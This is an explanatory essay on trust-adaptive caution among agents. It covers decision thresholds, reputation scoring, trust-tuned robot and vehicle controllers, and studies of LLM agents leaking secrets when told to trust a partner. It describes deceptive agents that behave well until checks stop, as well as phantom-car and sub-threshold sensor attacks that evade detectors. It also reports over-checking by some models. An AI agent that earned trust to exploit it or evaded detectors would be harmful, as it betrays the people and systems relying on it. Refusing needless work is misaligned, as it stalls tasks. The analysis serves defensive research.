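# Should an AI agent's caution depend on how trustworthy other agents seem?

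## What it means for caution to follow trust

An AI agent that works with other agents must repeatedly decide whether to check their work before acting on it. Suppose one agent asks another to add up a batch of invoices and gets back a total to pay. It can pay at once or redo the sum first, which takes time and computing power. Skipping the check does no harm if the partner was right, but the agent could lose a lot of money if the partner was wrong or lied. The agent can follow a fixed rule, such as redoing every sum from everyone, or it can decide based on how this partner has behaved so far.

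*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested this choice with a game. Four agents must assemble a four-part password to escape a room. Each knows the answer to only one puzzle, and can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits one, the game kills an agent at random, so waiting is dangerous too. Three of the agents ran on the language model under test, and the fourth followed a script. When the scripted agent was right in game after game, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% compared with copies given the same prompt but no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3.

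A *counterpart* is another agent that the agent deals with. *Caution* means the precautions an agent takes against a counterpart, such as making checks, withholding information, keeping its distance or refusing permissions. When a precaution can be measured, as in metres of distance or the share of messages checked, the amount is the *safety margin*. *Trustworthiness* is how the counterpart will in fact behave when the agent depends on it. The agent cannot observe that in advance, so it uses a *trust score*, its own numerical estimate. It may build the score from *direct evidence*, which is what it has observed of the counterpart itself. A score built from the reports of others is a *reputation*. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) notes that personal experience usually carries more weight than second-hand reports. However, an agent meeting a stranger has only the reports.

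*Fixed caution* means taking the same precautions with every counterpart in the same situation. *Trust-adaptive caution* means relaxing precautions as a counterpart's trust score rises and tightening them as it falls. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends trust-adaptive caution for agents that hand tasks to one another. Agents with low trust would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while agents with a high reputation would work with little intervention. *Rethinking Safety in Autonomous Ecosystems* (Halasz and Buhnova, 2022) proposes something similar for self-driving vehicles, but requires some safety mechanisms to stay available even at the highest level of trust. A precaution that no trust score can remove is called a *floor*.

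Whether to rely on another agent depends on the risks of the alternatives as well as on that agent's trust score. Jøsang illustrates this with an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person refuses to climb down it in a fire drill but may well use it in a real fire, when the rope is no stronger but staying inside is more dangerous.

### When a check pays for itself

The simplest rule for turning a score into a decision compares two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the counterpart has behaved well, *L* the loss if the agent relies on it and it has not, and *c* the cost of a check. Without a check the agent loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so it should check when

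(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent's partner is right 95% of the time, a mistake would lose $1,000, and a check costs $10. Without a check, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = $50, so the agent should check. The break-even reliability is *p* = 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of the check and *L* is the possible loss, which gives 0.99 here. If the partner were right 99.5% of the time, the expected loss would fall to $5, and the agent should let the work through. It should also let the 95% partner's work through if only $100 were at stake.

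Adaptive caution is appealing because it can cost less than treating all partners alike. Suppose one partner is reliable 95% of the time and another 99.9%. Checking both costs $20 a round, and checking neither has an expected cost of $51. Checking only the less reliable partner has an expected cost of $11, provided the agent knows which one that is.

Meteorologists have used the same rule for about a century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone who can protect against bad weather at cost *C*, or else risk a loss *L*, should do so whenever the forecast probability exceeds *C*/*L*. Published estimates of that ratio include 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a 5% chance of rain justifies covering the raisins, but a 5% chance of ice doesn't justify gritting the roads. Similarly, no single trust score can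 serve as the threshold for relying on another agent, because the threshold depends on the stakes.

For simplicity, the rule assumes that a check catches every fault and averts the whole loss. If a check caught only one fault in ten, its expected benefit in the example would drop from $50 to $5, and the agent should not run it. A check is also worth running only if its result could change what the agent does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) describes an archive team that can test a junior colleague's source at a cost of 0.30 units, when the result would lower later losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven language models in the study chose the test anyway.

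The rule also assumes that the agent cares only about its average losses over many rounds. That is reasonable for invoices but much less reasonable for a loss the agent could not survive. Falcone and Castelfranchi, whom Jøsang quotes, argue that some damage is too great to risk however improbable it is. Their argument supports a floor on caution even when the trust score is perfectly accurate.

### Estimating *p* from a record

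The agent still needs a value for *p*. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, supplied what became a standard method. Before any dealings, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. Each good or bad outcome then shifts the probabilities according to Bayes' theorem, and the result is always a curve from one family, the beta distributions. The average of that curve is the estimate:

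*p* ≈ (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

A stranger with no record starts with an estimate of 1/2. One good outcome raises it to 2/3, and a second to 3/4. Seven good outcomes and one bad give 0.8, slightly below the raw success rate of 0.875, because the starting estimate still has some influence after only eight observations. To use reports, the agent adds up the good and bad counts from each reporter, and Jøsang and Ismail let it reduce the counts from reporters with a poor reputation. Adding the counts is valid only if the reports are independent.

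In the example, a counterpart with no history needs 98 good outcomes in a row for its estimate to reach 0.99. If it has failed once, it needs 197 good outcomes in total. An agent that follows the rule at these stakes will therefore check for a long time before it relaxes.

An agent's caution also affects the evidence it will have for deciding how cautious to be later. In some settings the agent learns how the work turned out whether or not it checked, but in others it learns this only by checking, so the score stops changing once it stops checking. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent can pay for a backup that guarantees the job gets done, but it then learns nothing about the partner. If it delegates the job instead, it learns what the partner can do.

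The beta estimate depends only on the two totals, so a failure yesterday counts the same as one three years ago. This is right if *p* never changes, but counterparts do change when their owners update them, when they break down, or when they switch between modes of working. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, note that many researchers regard the assumption of a constant *p* as a serious limitation. The usual remedy is *forgetting*, in which the agent multiplies the old counts by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new observation, so that older evidence counts for less.

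Another adjustment is to weight failures more heavily than successes. Jøsang and Ismail's method allows this because a piece of feedback can carry any weight. The table covers one counterpart's five good outcomes, one bad one and five more good ones. ElSalamouny and colleagues calculated the values as far as the failure, using a forgetting factor of 0.5. The later row and the last column, where a failure counts as three, use the same formula.

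| Record so far | Plain estimate | With forgetting | Failures count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Five good | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Then one bad | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Then five good | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Each adjustment lowers the estimate by about 0.25 after the failure, compared with 0.11 for the plain count. With forgetting, the estimate is almost back to its earlier level after five good outcomes. With triple weighting, the failure affects the estimate for longer, but a new failure has less effect as the record grows. After 98 good outcomes, one failure counted three times lowers the estimate only from 0.99 to 0.96, while forgetting would still lower it to about 0.50. An agent that has to react quickly to failures and also remember them for a long time needs both adjustments or a more sophisticated method.

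Each adjustment has a drawback. Forgetting limits how high the score can go, because the agent only ever has a limited amount of recent evidence. The estimate can never pass 0.75 with a factor of 0.5, or about 0.92 with a factor of 0.9. The threshold in the invoice example is 0.99, so an agent with either setting would keep checking even a flawless partner forever, and its caution would be fixed in practice despite appearing adaptive.

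Triple weighting makes the score a biased estimate of a partner's reliability. A partner that is right 95% of the time will settle at a score of about 0.86, and the agent will expect to lose $136 when the true expected loss is $50. Richardson's threshold is optimal only for probabilities that match actual frequencies. A designer may still want the extra caution, but it is harder to see when built into the score than when stated openly as a floor.

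Language models seem to follow neither scheme closely. In Chen's game, trust recovered more slowly after an early failure than it formed with a clean record, which resembles weighting failures more heavily. But the spacing of failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in consecutive games, but 24% after two failures four games apart, even though the second failure was more recent in that case. A plain count would treat both histories the same, and forgetting would lead to more checks when the failures were spaced apart. Chen guesses that the models carry forward a compressed story about each partner, and that two failures side by side make a better story. The samples were small, with ten runs for each schedule of failures.

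### Misplaced trust and false distrust

An agent that acts on a trust score can make two kinds of mistake. It can be less cautious with a counterpart that will harm it (*misplaced trust*), or it can treat an honest counterpart as dangerous because of noise, error or slander (*false distrust*). In the invoice example, misplaced trust costs $1,000 each time a bad total gets through, and false distrust costs $10 for each needless check. The threshold is as high as 0.99 because the first cost is a hundred times the second.

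The gap is sometimes narrower. Halasz and Buhnova describe two self-driving vehicles meeting at an intersection. If one fails to recognise that the other is malicious, they may crash head-on. If it wrongly takes an honest vehicle for a malicious one, it brakes harder than necessary and holds up everyone behind it. Distrust can also provoke more distrust. A car speeds up to overtake, and the car in front interprets this as an attack and accelerates away. The overtaking car interprets that response as hostile and falls back, and the cycle starts again.

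Honest agents can be wrongly distrusted. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* gives the example of a computer in a shared network that should forward other members' data. A temporary network fault makes it look unreliable, its reputation drops, and the other members refuse it service. Hoffman and colleagues see a trade-off here that no formula removes. The more harshly a system treats agents that alternate between good and bad behaviour, the harder it becomes for newcomers and reformed agents to gain acceptance.

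Chen's game shows how much harm needless checking can do. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as often with a reliable partner as it did without any history, 5.7 times a game compared with 6.2. In the games where the partner sometimes failed, its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. In those games, 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. Chen's rules penalized delay, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about settings where waiting does little harm.

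Chu and Huang's evidence does not depend on such a penalty. They wrote 324 scenarios with costs and probabilities exact enough to compute the best action at every step. In 32 of them, the best action was to skip an early test of the partner, but the seven models bought 108 needless tests between them. Of those, 61 could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the opposite mistake and skipped a test worth buying. These errors are avoidable, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios. But it was given the partner's rules of behaviour, which agents outside a benchmark rarely have.

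### Counterparts that know the rule

The weather version of the rule works so well because the forecaster can estimate *p* from past seasons, and the farmer's policy on covering the raisins has no effect on whether it rains. Chen's scripted partner was like the weather in this respect, since its failures followed a schedule set in advance.

A *deceptive agent* behaves well to win trust and then uses that trust to do harm. Under the rule in the invoice example, its best plan is to deliver 98 correct totals, which brings its score to 0.99 and ends the checks, and then to deliver a false one. The score accurately summarizes the agent's record but is useless for predicting what it will do next. If small jobs count as much as large ones, the agent may need little effort to earn that score. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk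 tasks. Weighting each outcome by the money involved, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

People exploited trust in this way long before AI agents did. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying. In a case Halasz and Buhnova cite, car makers installed software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. Language models playing sellers can find ways to exploit trust without being instructed to, according to *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026).

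More observations do not solve this problem, because they reduce uncertainty about *p*, an agent's probability of behaving well, only if *p* is constant. A deceptive agent's *p* is close to 1 while it is being checked and close to 0 once the checks stop.

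## Robots that let trusted neighbours come closer

Robots that share a warehouse or a road face a physical version of the invoice problem. Keeping well clear of every other machine is safe but slow, and a robot that gives way to everyone may never reach its destination. If it knew which neighbours would give way, it could detour only around the others. Engineers can measure a robot's caution in metres and metres per second. They can also use a neighbour's brakes and acceleration to calculate how much harm it could do before the robot reacts.

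### Control barrier functions

Many robot controllers keep robots at a safe distance with a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that measures how far the robot is from the unsafe region. Suppose two robots must never come within 2 metres of each other. Then *h* can be the distance between them in metres minus 2, so it equals 10 when they are 12 metres apart and zero when they are 2 metres apart. The robots are safe as long as *h* never drops below zero.

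A controller that reacted only at the limit would react too late, so it restricts how fast *h* may fall on the way there:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α × *h*

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes, which is negative when the robots are getting closer. The right side limits how fast *h* may fall, and α (alpha) is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 0.5, the gap may shrink by 5 metres per second when *h* is 10, but only 0.5 metres per second when *h* is 1. A robot that always closes in at the maximum permitted speed halves the remaining gap every 1.4 seconds and never reaches the limit.

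Many times a second, the controller works out the command that would take the robot towards its goal. If that command satisfies the inequality, the robot follows it. Otherwise the controller picks the closest command that does. Each neighbour adds an inequality, and the command has to satisfy all of them. Since the robot can't control its neighbours, it assumes that each will make the worst move that is plausible given its recent motion.

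A low α makes the robot slow down early and take wide detours, while a high α lets it keep its speed until it is close to a neighbour. Designers usually use fixed caution, which means they choose α in advance and use the same α for every neighbour.

### Turning motion into trust

*Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022) gives each neighbour its own α and adjusts it according to how much the robot trusts that neighbour. This changes how fast the robot may approach the minimum distance, where *h* = 0, but not the minimum distance itself.

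The trust score has two parts. The first, the distance score, measures the margin between the neighbour's actual motion and the worst motion the robot could still cope with by making its best evasive move. The score is 0 when there is no margin and rises towards 1 as the margin grows. Despite its name, it compares velocities, so a nearby robot that is moving away can score well.

The second part, the direction score, compares the neighbour's heading with the heading the robot expected based on the neighbour's presumed destination. A neighbour that turns further away from the robot than its route requires gets a higher score, and one that turns towards the robot gets a lower score. If the robot doesn't know the destination, it can assume that the neighbour is heading straight for it, and its trust then grows if the neighbour goes somewhere else.

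Let *D* be the distance score, *A* the direction score and *m* the minimum distance score that the designer considers comfortable. Then:

- if *D* is at least *m*, trust = (*D* − *m*) × *A*
- if *D* is below *m*, trust = (*D* − *m*) × (1 − *A*)

The trust scale runs from −1, for a neighbour that is certainly an adversary, to 1, for one that is certainly a cooperator. Suppose *m* is 0.5. A neighbour that leaves plenty of room (*D* = 0.8) has a trust score of 0.27 if its heading is reassuring (*A* = 0.9), but only 0.06 if it is worrying (*A* = 0.2). A neighbour that leaves little room (*D* = 0.2) scores −0.03 with the reassuring heading and −0.24 with the worrying one. The distance score determines whether trust is positive or negative, and the direction score affects how strong it is.

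The trust score then sets how fast α changes, with positive scores raising it and negative scores lowering it. Each score describes only the present moment, but α adds them up and so serves as a record of the neighbour's behaviour. The basic rule doesn't discount old evidence, so after a neighbour has moved considerately for a minute, α is high and takes time to come down.

Sometimes α has to rise for a reason unrelated to trust. When neighbours box the robot in, there may be no command that satisfies every inequality, and the controller has to relax one of them to act. Parwana and colleagues describe an extreme case in which adversaries surround the robot and leave it no way out. Its α keeps rising until *h* reaches zero and a collision is unavoidable, so the floor holds only while the robot has a safe move.

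### What the robots gained

Parwana and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation with three cooperative robots, each heading for its own target. A pursuer chased one of them, and two indifferent robots drove across the area. The cooperative robots didn't know what kind any other robot was, and α started at 0.8 for every pair. When α adapted to trust, all three stayed close to their direct routes and reached their targets in time, but when α was fixed at 0.8, they swerved far off course and failed to arrive.

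The experiment tested only one scenario, and the fixed controller had to keep a value of α that the researchers call very conservative. The adaptive controller could change α, and raised it even for the pursuer. It may therefore have succeeded because a higher α suited the scenario, whether or not the trust score distinguished between the robots. The published settings also seem to contain an error, because they set *m* to 1. The distance score never reaches 1, so trust could never be positive, but the paper reports positive trust even in the pursuer. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the released code.

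*Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023), a follow-up, makes a somewhat fairer comparison. In a similar scenario, the fixed controller with α at 0.8 eventually had no permitted command left. Parwana and Panagou then set its α to 2 for robots correctly labelled as cooperative and 0.8 for the rest. It still steered too far from the other robots and missed its goals, so accurate labels alone were not enough. A fixed α of 2 for every robot would have been a more informative test, but neither study includes it.

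The follow-up also shows that the trust score responds to how other robots appear to move. At one point the chased robot turned back towards its two partners, and its trust in them briefly became negative because they seemed to be moving towards it. Later it briefly trusted the pursuer, which had slowed down as it got closer.

Parwana and Panagou state clearly that they classify motion, not intentions. This is reasonable because a slow pursuer is easy to dodge, so the robot needs less room at that moment than it would with a fast but careless neighbour. But it causes trouble when α rises because the pursuer is moving slowly, and the pursuer then speeds up.

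The pursuer slowed down automatically as it approached because its steering rule made its speed depend on its distance from the target. A deceptive robot could do the same on purpose, approaching gently until the score α had climbed and then accelerating. The robot it approached might not predict this. In the 2022 simulation, each robot assumed that a neighbour's velocity would change by at most 10% in each step of 0.05 seconds. That allows a change of 0.2 metres per second for a neighbour moving at 2 metres per second, but none for a parked neighbour, so the robot would not predict a sudden lunge from a standstill.

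### Brakes and the guarantee

The 2022 proof that *h* stays above zero assumes that the robot can carry out any command, including any amount of braking, but real brakes have limits. Suppose a robot can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second (5 m/s²), and it is heading for a stationary neighbour with *h* at 10 metres. The permitted speed is α × *h*. To keep to the rule as the gap closes, the robot must brake at α² × *h*. If it brakes as hard as it can, its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its maximum braking rate.

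| α | Permitted speed | Braking needed to keep to the rule | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m |
| 0.8 | 8 m/s | 6.4 m/s² | 6.4 m |
| 1 | 10 m/s | 10 m/s² | 10 m |
| 2 | 20 m/s | 40 m/s² | 40 m |

With α at 0.5, the robot can stop 7.5 metres before the limit. With α at 2, it needs 40 metres to stop but has only 10, so it crosses the limit at about 17 metres per second. With α at 0.8, the simulation's starting value, this robot could not brake hard enough to keep to the rule, although it could still stop before the limit.

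The highest α that leaves room to stop is √(2*b*/*h*), where *b* is the braking power. This is 1 at a gap of 10 metres and about 2.2 at a gap of 2 metres. A high α is more dangerous far from the neighbour than close to it, because the rule lets speed grow in proportion to distance, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed. In this example, capping the robot's speed at 5 metres per second, however much it trusts the neighbour, would leave it room to stop at every distance with an α of 2.

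Brakes also limit how quickly a robot can withdraw its trust. Suppose the robot is travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from the limit, when the neighbour does something alarming and α falls from 2 to 0.5. The permitted speed drops at once to 5 metres per second, but the robot needs three seconds to slow down that much and will cross the limit in about half a second. The robot should therefore relax its caution only as far as it can still brake in time if its trust falls.

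Parwana and Panagou extended the theory to robots with limited controls and tested it on a car following another car. The following car started 100 metres behind the leader, travelling at 20 m/s. The leader was travelling at 10 m/s and then slowed further. The following car had to stay at least 10 metres back, with braking limited to about 3.9 m/s². A controller with fixed settings reached a point where no available command satisfied all its constraints. A controller that could adjust its settings always found such a command and kept the minimum gap for the full 50 seconds. It relaxed one setting as the brakes neared their limit and restored it later.

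That test did not involve trust. According to the accompanying theorem, the robot can stay safe exactly when a suitable way of adjusting the settings exists, but the theorem gives no general method for finding one. The paper's algorithm looks only one step ahead, so the robot can still get into a situation where it is too late to brake.

### Trust that can only rise

*Trust-aware Safe Control for Autonomous Navigation* (Ejaz and Inoue, 2023) applies adjustable barriers to a self-driving car among pedestrians. Trust here means confidence that the pedestrian is paying attention. The car uses a camera to check for phone use, eye contact and a steady posture. In the driving simulation, eye contact made up 50% of the attention score, phone use 40% and posture 10%. The phone detector classified about 93% of its test images correctly.

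The controller plans in short time steps and limits how much *h* can shrink in each one. In the simulation, the limit was 8% for a pedestrian given no trust and 63% for one given full trust. The minimum distance was the same for every pedestrian. When the car drove between an attentive pedestrian and a distracted one, it passed closer to the attentive one but kept at least the minimum distance from both.

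A sudden fall in trust could leave the car in a position that the stricter rule forbids, and the controller might then steer or brake drastically. The researchers avoided this by never letting trust fall during the driving simulation, so a pedestrian who looks at the car and then takes out a phone keeps all the trust already earned.

Even a pedestrian who never pays much attention gains the car's trust under this rule. With the published settings, someone with a constant attention score of 0.3 would start with a trust of about 0.17 and reach full trust after 35 camera frames. In the simulated encounters the car passed before this mattered, but it could matter for a car waiting at a crossing. To avoid sudden manoeuvres, the design gives up half of trust-adaptive caution, because it doesn't tighten precautions when trust falls.

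Whether the controller kept enough distance also depended on how far ahead it planned. In a simpler simulation with two moving obstacles, a controller that planned one step ahead came closer than the minimum distance. Planning two or three steps ahead kept the minimum distance but didn't give the less trusted obstacle extra room. Planning four steps ahead did both. The controller's predictions were based on the obstacles moving at constant velocity, as the simulated ones did.

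### When trust moves the boundary

Trust can also change the size of the protected space. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a computer that manages a road junction without traffic lights. Each approaching car requests a path. The computer simulates the path, reserves a buffer of space and time around the car, and refuses the request if that buffer overlaps another car's. Cars that the computer trusts to follow their approved path can have a small buffer, and the others need a large one. With the default settings, the trust score equals the beta estimate, with good points for keeping to the path and bad points for straying or colliding.

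In the simulations, between 20% and 100% of the cars were unreliable, and a learning algorithm chose the buffers. Cheng and colleagues found that giving the algorithm the trust scores reduced collisions by 18 to 72%. With the scores, it caused 64 to 89% fewer collisions than giving every car the same small buffer. The 72% reduction came from the runs in which every car was unreliable, which is surprising because the method is meant to tell cars apart. Perhaps the scores also helped the algorithm estimate how dangerous the traffic was overall.

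The trust-adaptive manager still allowed some collisions, because its training rewarded small buffers to keep traffic moving. When the researchers removed that reward and penalised collisions heavily, the algorithm learned to use large buffers and the collisions stopped. There would have been little need to take risks on trusted cars if safety had been the only aim, but the trust scores were useful because the junction also had to let many cars through.

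Cheng and colleagues also tested the score on platoons, lines of cars that drive close together and exchange data. Some cars attacked by sending false acceleration data. After attacking, a car with a good record lost trust more slowly than a newcomer did, because a new failure changes the beta estimate less as the record grows. This gives a deceptive car a reason to behave well first.

### Attacks on connected cars

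*Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) describes a junction designed to account for attackers. A roadside computer keeps the queue of approaching cars, scores how far each can be trusted and tells each car which others it must stay clear of. An attacker can register cars that don't exist, which is dangerous because a car normally keeps its distance only from the one directly ahead in the queue. If that car is fake, the follower may run into the real car ahead of it.

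The defence makes the follower more careful while still keeping it away from a suspect car, which may be real. If the car ahead has a score below 0.9, the follower must also stay clear of the next one, and so on up to the first car with a score of at least 0.9. In simulation, a phantom car could cause rear-end and side collisions without this defence, but neither happened with it.

The scoring makes it hard to store up trust. A car earns 0.6 points for each check it passes and loses 1,000, 100, 50 or 1 for a failure, depending on the check. Older points fade. If there are four checks and a tenth of the older points fade at each update, a car that passes every check can never hold more than 24 good points. A 1,000-point penalty then cuts its score to about 0.02. This is a much stronger response than the platoon score gives, but penalties fade too. At the same rate, the car's score would be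 back above 0.9 after about 60 updates without a failure.

The safety proof holds only if a single violation pushes the car's score below 0.9 at the next update. The penalty is 1,000 points if others cannot see a car where it reports itself to be, but only 1 point for breaking a rule of the road, such as the minimum gap, and that may not be enough. The proof also assumes that the roadside computer is honest and that attackers avoid collisions involving their own cars, so it would not cover someone who had hijacked another person's car and didn't care if it crashed.

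Ahmad and colleagues account for braking when the computer reorders the queue. In their simulation, a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour needs about 76 metres to stop. They add a small safety gap, so the reordering has to finish at least 80 metres before the point where the paths cross.

*Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Trust-Aware Robust Event-Triggered Control* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2024) later combined this defence with adjustable barriers. Its method multiplies the rate at which a car may approach another by the other car's trust score. A newcomer starts with a score of zero, so other cars may not close in on it until it has earned some trust. In simulations with 30 cars, average travel time was 17 to 20% shorter than with a fixed, fairly strict barrier.

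The 2024 study also found an attack that defeated the 2023 design. The attacker combined phantom cars with errors in the position and speed data that were too small for the system's fault detector to notice but large enough to cause a collision. Ahmad and colleagues prevented it by treating all position and speed data as if they contained the largest error that could slip past the detector. With their settings, if that error is 0.5 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed, each car must leave an extra 1.9 metres. This applies to every neighbour, including the most trusted, so the defence worked by increasing the part of the car's caution that doesn't depend on trust.

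They also examined false distrust, in which the computer mistakes a real car for a phantom. Other cars may then move ahead of the real car in the queue, but each drops its safety constraint for that car only if its own camera detects nothing there. Between 95% and 99.96% of simulated cases ended without a collision, as camera accuracy ranged from 85% to 95%. The cameras therefore corrected most of the computer's mistakes, but there is no protection when a camera misses the real car.

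More recent designs keep separate scores for different parts of a neighbour's behaviour. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) deals with cars that share what their sensors detect. A malicious car could report almost everything correctly but leave out one vehicle in another car's path, and it would still look honest if its reports were averaged. The paper's method, SABER, scores each car separately on each object and uses the lowest of these scores to limit the car's overall trust. One mistake could therefore greatly reduce trust in an honest car, and the paper derives conditions under which the extra false alarms stay within a bound.

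In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), each robot keeps a separate trust history for every incoming communication link. An attacker may corrupt a robot, which compromises everything it sends, or only the link between two honest robots.

Separate scores make it harder to hide a lie among many true reports made at the same time. But a robot can also deceive over time, by cooperating on most occasions and failing when it chooses. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) scores robots partly on whether they complete their assigned jobs, but leaves adversaries that behave this way to future study.

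## Language-model agents that tell trusted partners more

Agents built on language models often hold data that other agents need for their work, such as salaries, customer records or passwords. For these agents, caution mostly means withholding information. Unlike a robot, which can back away from a neighbour it no longer trusts, they can't take back a secret they have shared, so a deceptive partner may need to gain their trust only once.

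Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how much more a language-model agent reveals when its trust in a partner is set higher. A holder agent had sensitive data, and a seeker agent asked it for help with a task. The researchers set the holder's trust to 0.1 (low), 0.5 (default) or 0.9 (high). They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 invented scenarios, six set in companies, seven in deep-sea archaeology and six in a Mars colony. The agents had no tools, no network access and no memory of earlier runs.

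The holders generally revealed more when the trust setting was higher. Xu and colleagues call this the *trust-vulnerability paradox*, in which the trust that helps agents work together also leads them to disclose more than they should.

### The least a partner needs to know

In the paper's main example, the seeker is a project manager planning next quarter's budget who asks the holder what the team costs. The holder has each employee's name, salary, performance rating and home address. The seeker needs only one number, such as a total monthly payroll of $50,000. That number is the *minimum necessary information*, the least the seeker needs to finish the task.

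Xu and colleagues predicted that a holder with low trust would give only the total. With default trust it might add averages, such as $8,000 for senior engineers and $6,000 for mid-level ones, and with high trust it might give a list of names and salaries. Even the averages would reveal one person's salary if the team had only one senior engineer.

The minimum information an agent needs to share depends on the task, not on who is asking. A manager who has earned more trust still doesn't need names to plan a budget. Under the rule from the invoice example, even a tiny chance of misuse is reason enough to withhold the names, because withholding them has no downside.

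Trust matters more when the seeker can't do the task without the secret. In one of the deep-sea scenarios, the seeker needs an access code to repair part of a submarine. The repair can't happen if the holder refuses, so the holder has to weigh the need for the repair against the chance that the seeker will misuse the code.

### Measuring the leaks

The *over-exposure rate* is the share of conversations in which the holder's final answer reveals more than the minimum. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, the rate was 0.12 at low trust, 0.42 at default trust and 0.50 at high trust.

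*Authorization drift* measures how much that rate depends on trust. It is the variance of the three rates, meaning the average squared distance from their mean. DeepSeek's mean rate is (0.12 + 0.42 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.347, so its drift is

[(0.12 − 0.347)² + (0.42 − 0.347)² + (0.50 − 0.347)²] / 3 ≈ 0.0268.

A drift of zero means trust made no difference. The highest possible value is 0.222, which occurs when a holder switches from never leaking to always leaking.

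The table gives the rates for four models and three frameworks, which are software packages that pass messages between agents. The GPT entry is an OpenAI model whose version the paper doesn't specify, and Llama-3-8B is a small model from Meta that the researchers ran on their own computer.

| Model | Framework | Low trust | Default trust | High trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
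| DeepSeek | AgentScope | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen | AgentScope | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B | AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |
| DeepSeek | AutoGen | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.0068 |
| DeepSeek | LangGraph | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.0093 |

The last drift figure differs from the published one. Xu and colleagues report 0.0296 for LangGraph, which would make it the framework most sensitive to trust, but the drift calculated from their three rates is 0.0093, between the figures for AutoGen and AgentScope.

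A low drift doesn't mean that an agent keeps secrets well. DeepSeek had the lowest drift on AutoGen, but it leaked there in 38% of conversations even at low trust, compared with 12% on AgentScope. That 26-percentage-point difference is as large as the average effect of raising trust from low to high across the three message-passing frameworks.

Drift is also the same whether leaks rise or fall by a given amount. In one company scenario on AutoGen, DeepSeek's leak rate fell from 0.8 at low trust to 0.4 at the two higher settings, giving a drift of 0.036. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 would have given the same drift.

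In most scenarios, Llama-3-8B went from never leaking to always leaking as trust rose, a jump that the averages hide. However, the 1,488 conversations average only about four for each combination of scenario, trust level and table row, so the overall increase is clearer than the result for any single scenario.

### What the trust setting did

The researchers decided how much each holder trusted its partner, so the holders didn't form their own opinion of the seekers. In one scenario, the holder plays the manager of a gold company having dinner with a client called Jay. The researchers instructed it either that it doesn't trust Jay at all or that "you trust Jay very much".

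The trust level was also meant to control how strictly the holder guarded its data. A higher level made the holder less inclined to refuse or verify a request and more inclined to add detail, so some of the extra leakage was built into the experiment. The results therefore don't show how much a statement of trust would matter by itself.

Trusted seekers were also no more honest than distrusted ones, since the researchers changed only the trust level within each scenario. The study therefore measures the effect of a trust setting, but it can't show whether agents judge their partners well or whether trust-adaptive caution works better than fixed caution. Testing either would require both honest and dishonest seekers, and a holder with some evidence for telling them apart.

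Some of the disclosures that counted as leaks may also have been good decisions. In another scenario, the gold warehouse catches fire, the manager can't move the gold alone, and an employee asks for the password to help. On AgentScope, GPT and DeepSeek never revealed it at low trust and always revealed it at default and high trust. Giving the password to a trusted employee in a fire seems sensible, but it raised the over-exposure rate.

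The claim that trust improves collaboration has little support. Xu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B's task success rose from about 0.05 at low trust to 0.22 without a trust instruction and 0.71 at high trust. These numbers are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the figure they cite for task success plots over-exposure. The paper gives no separate data on success. In the payroll example, a holder that gives only the total has already completed the task, so more disclosure can't improve the result. In the fire example, handing over the password could count as both a success and a leak.

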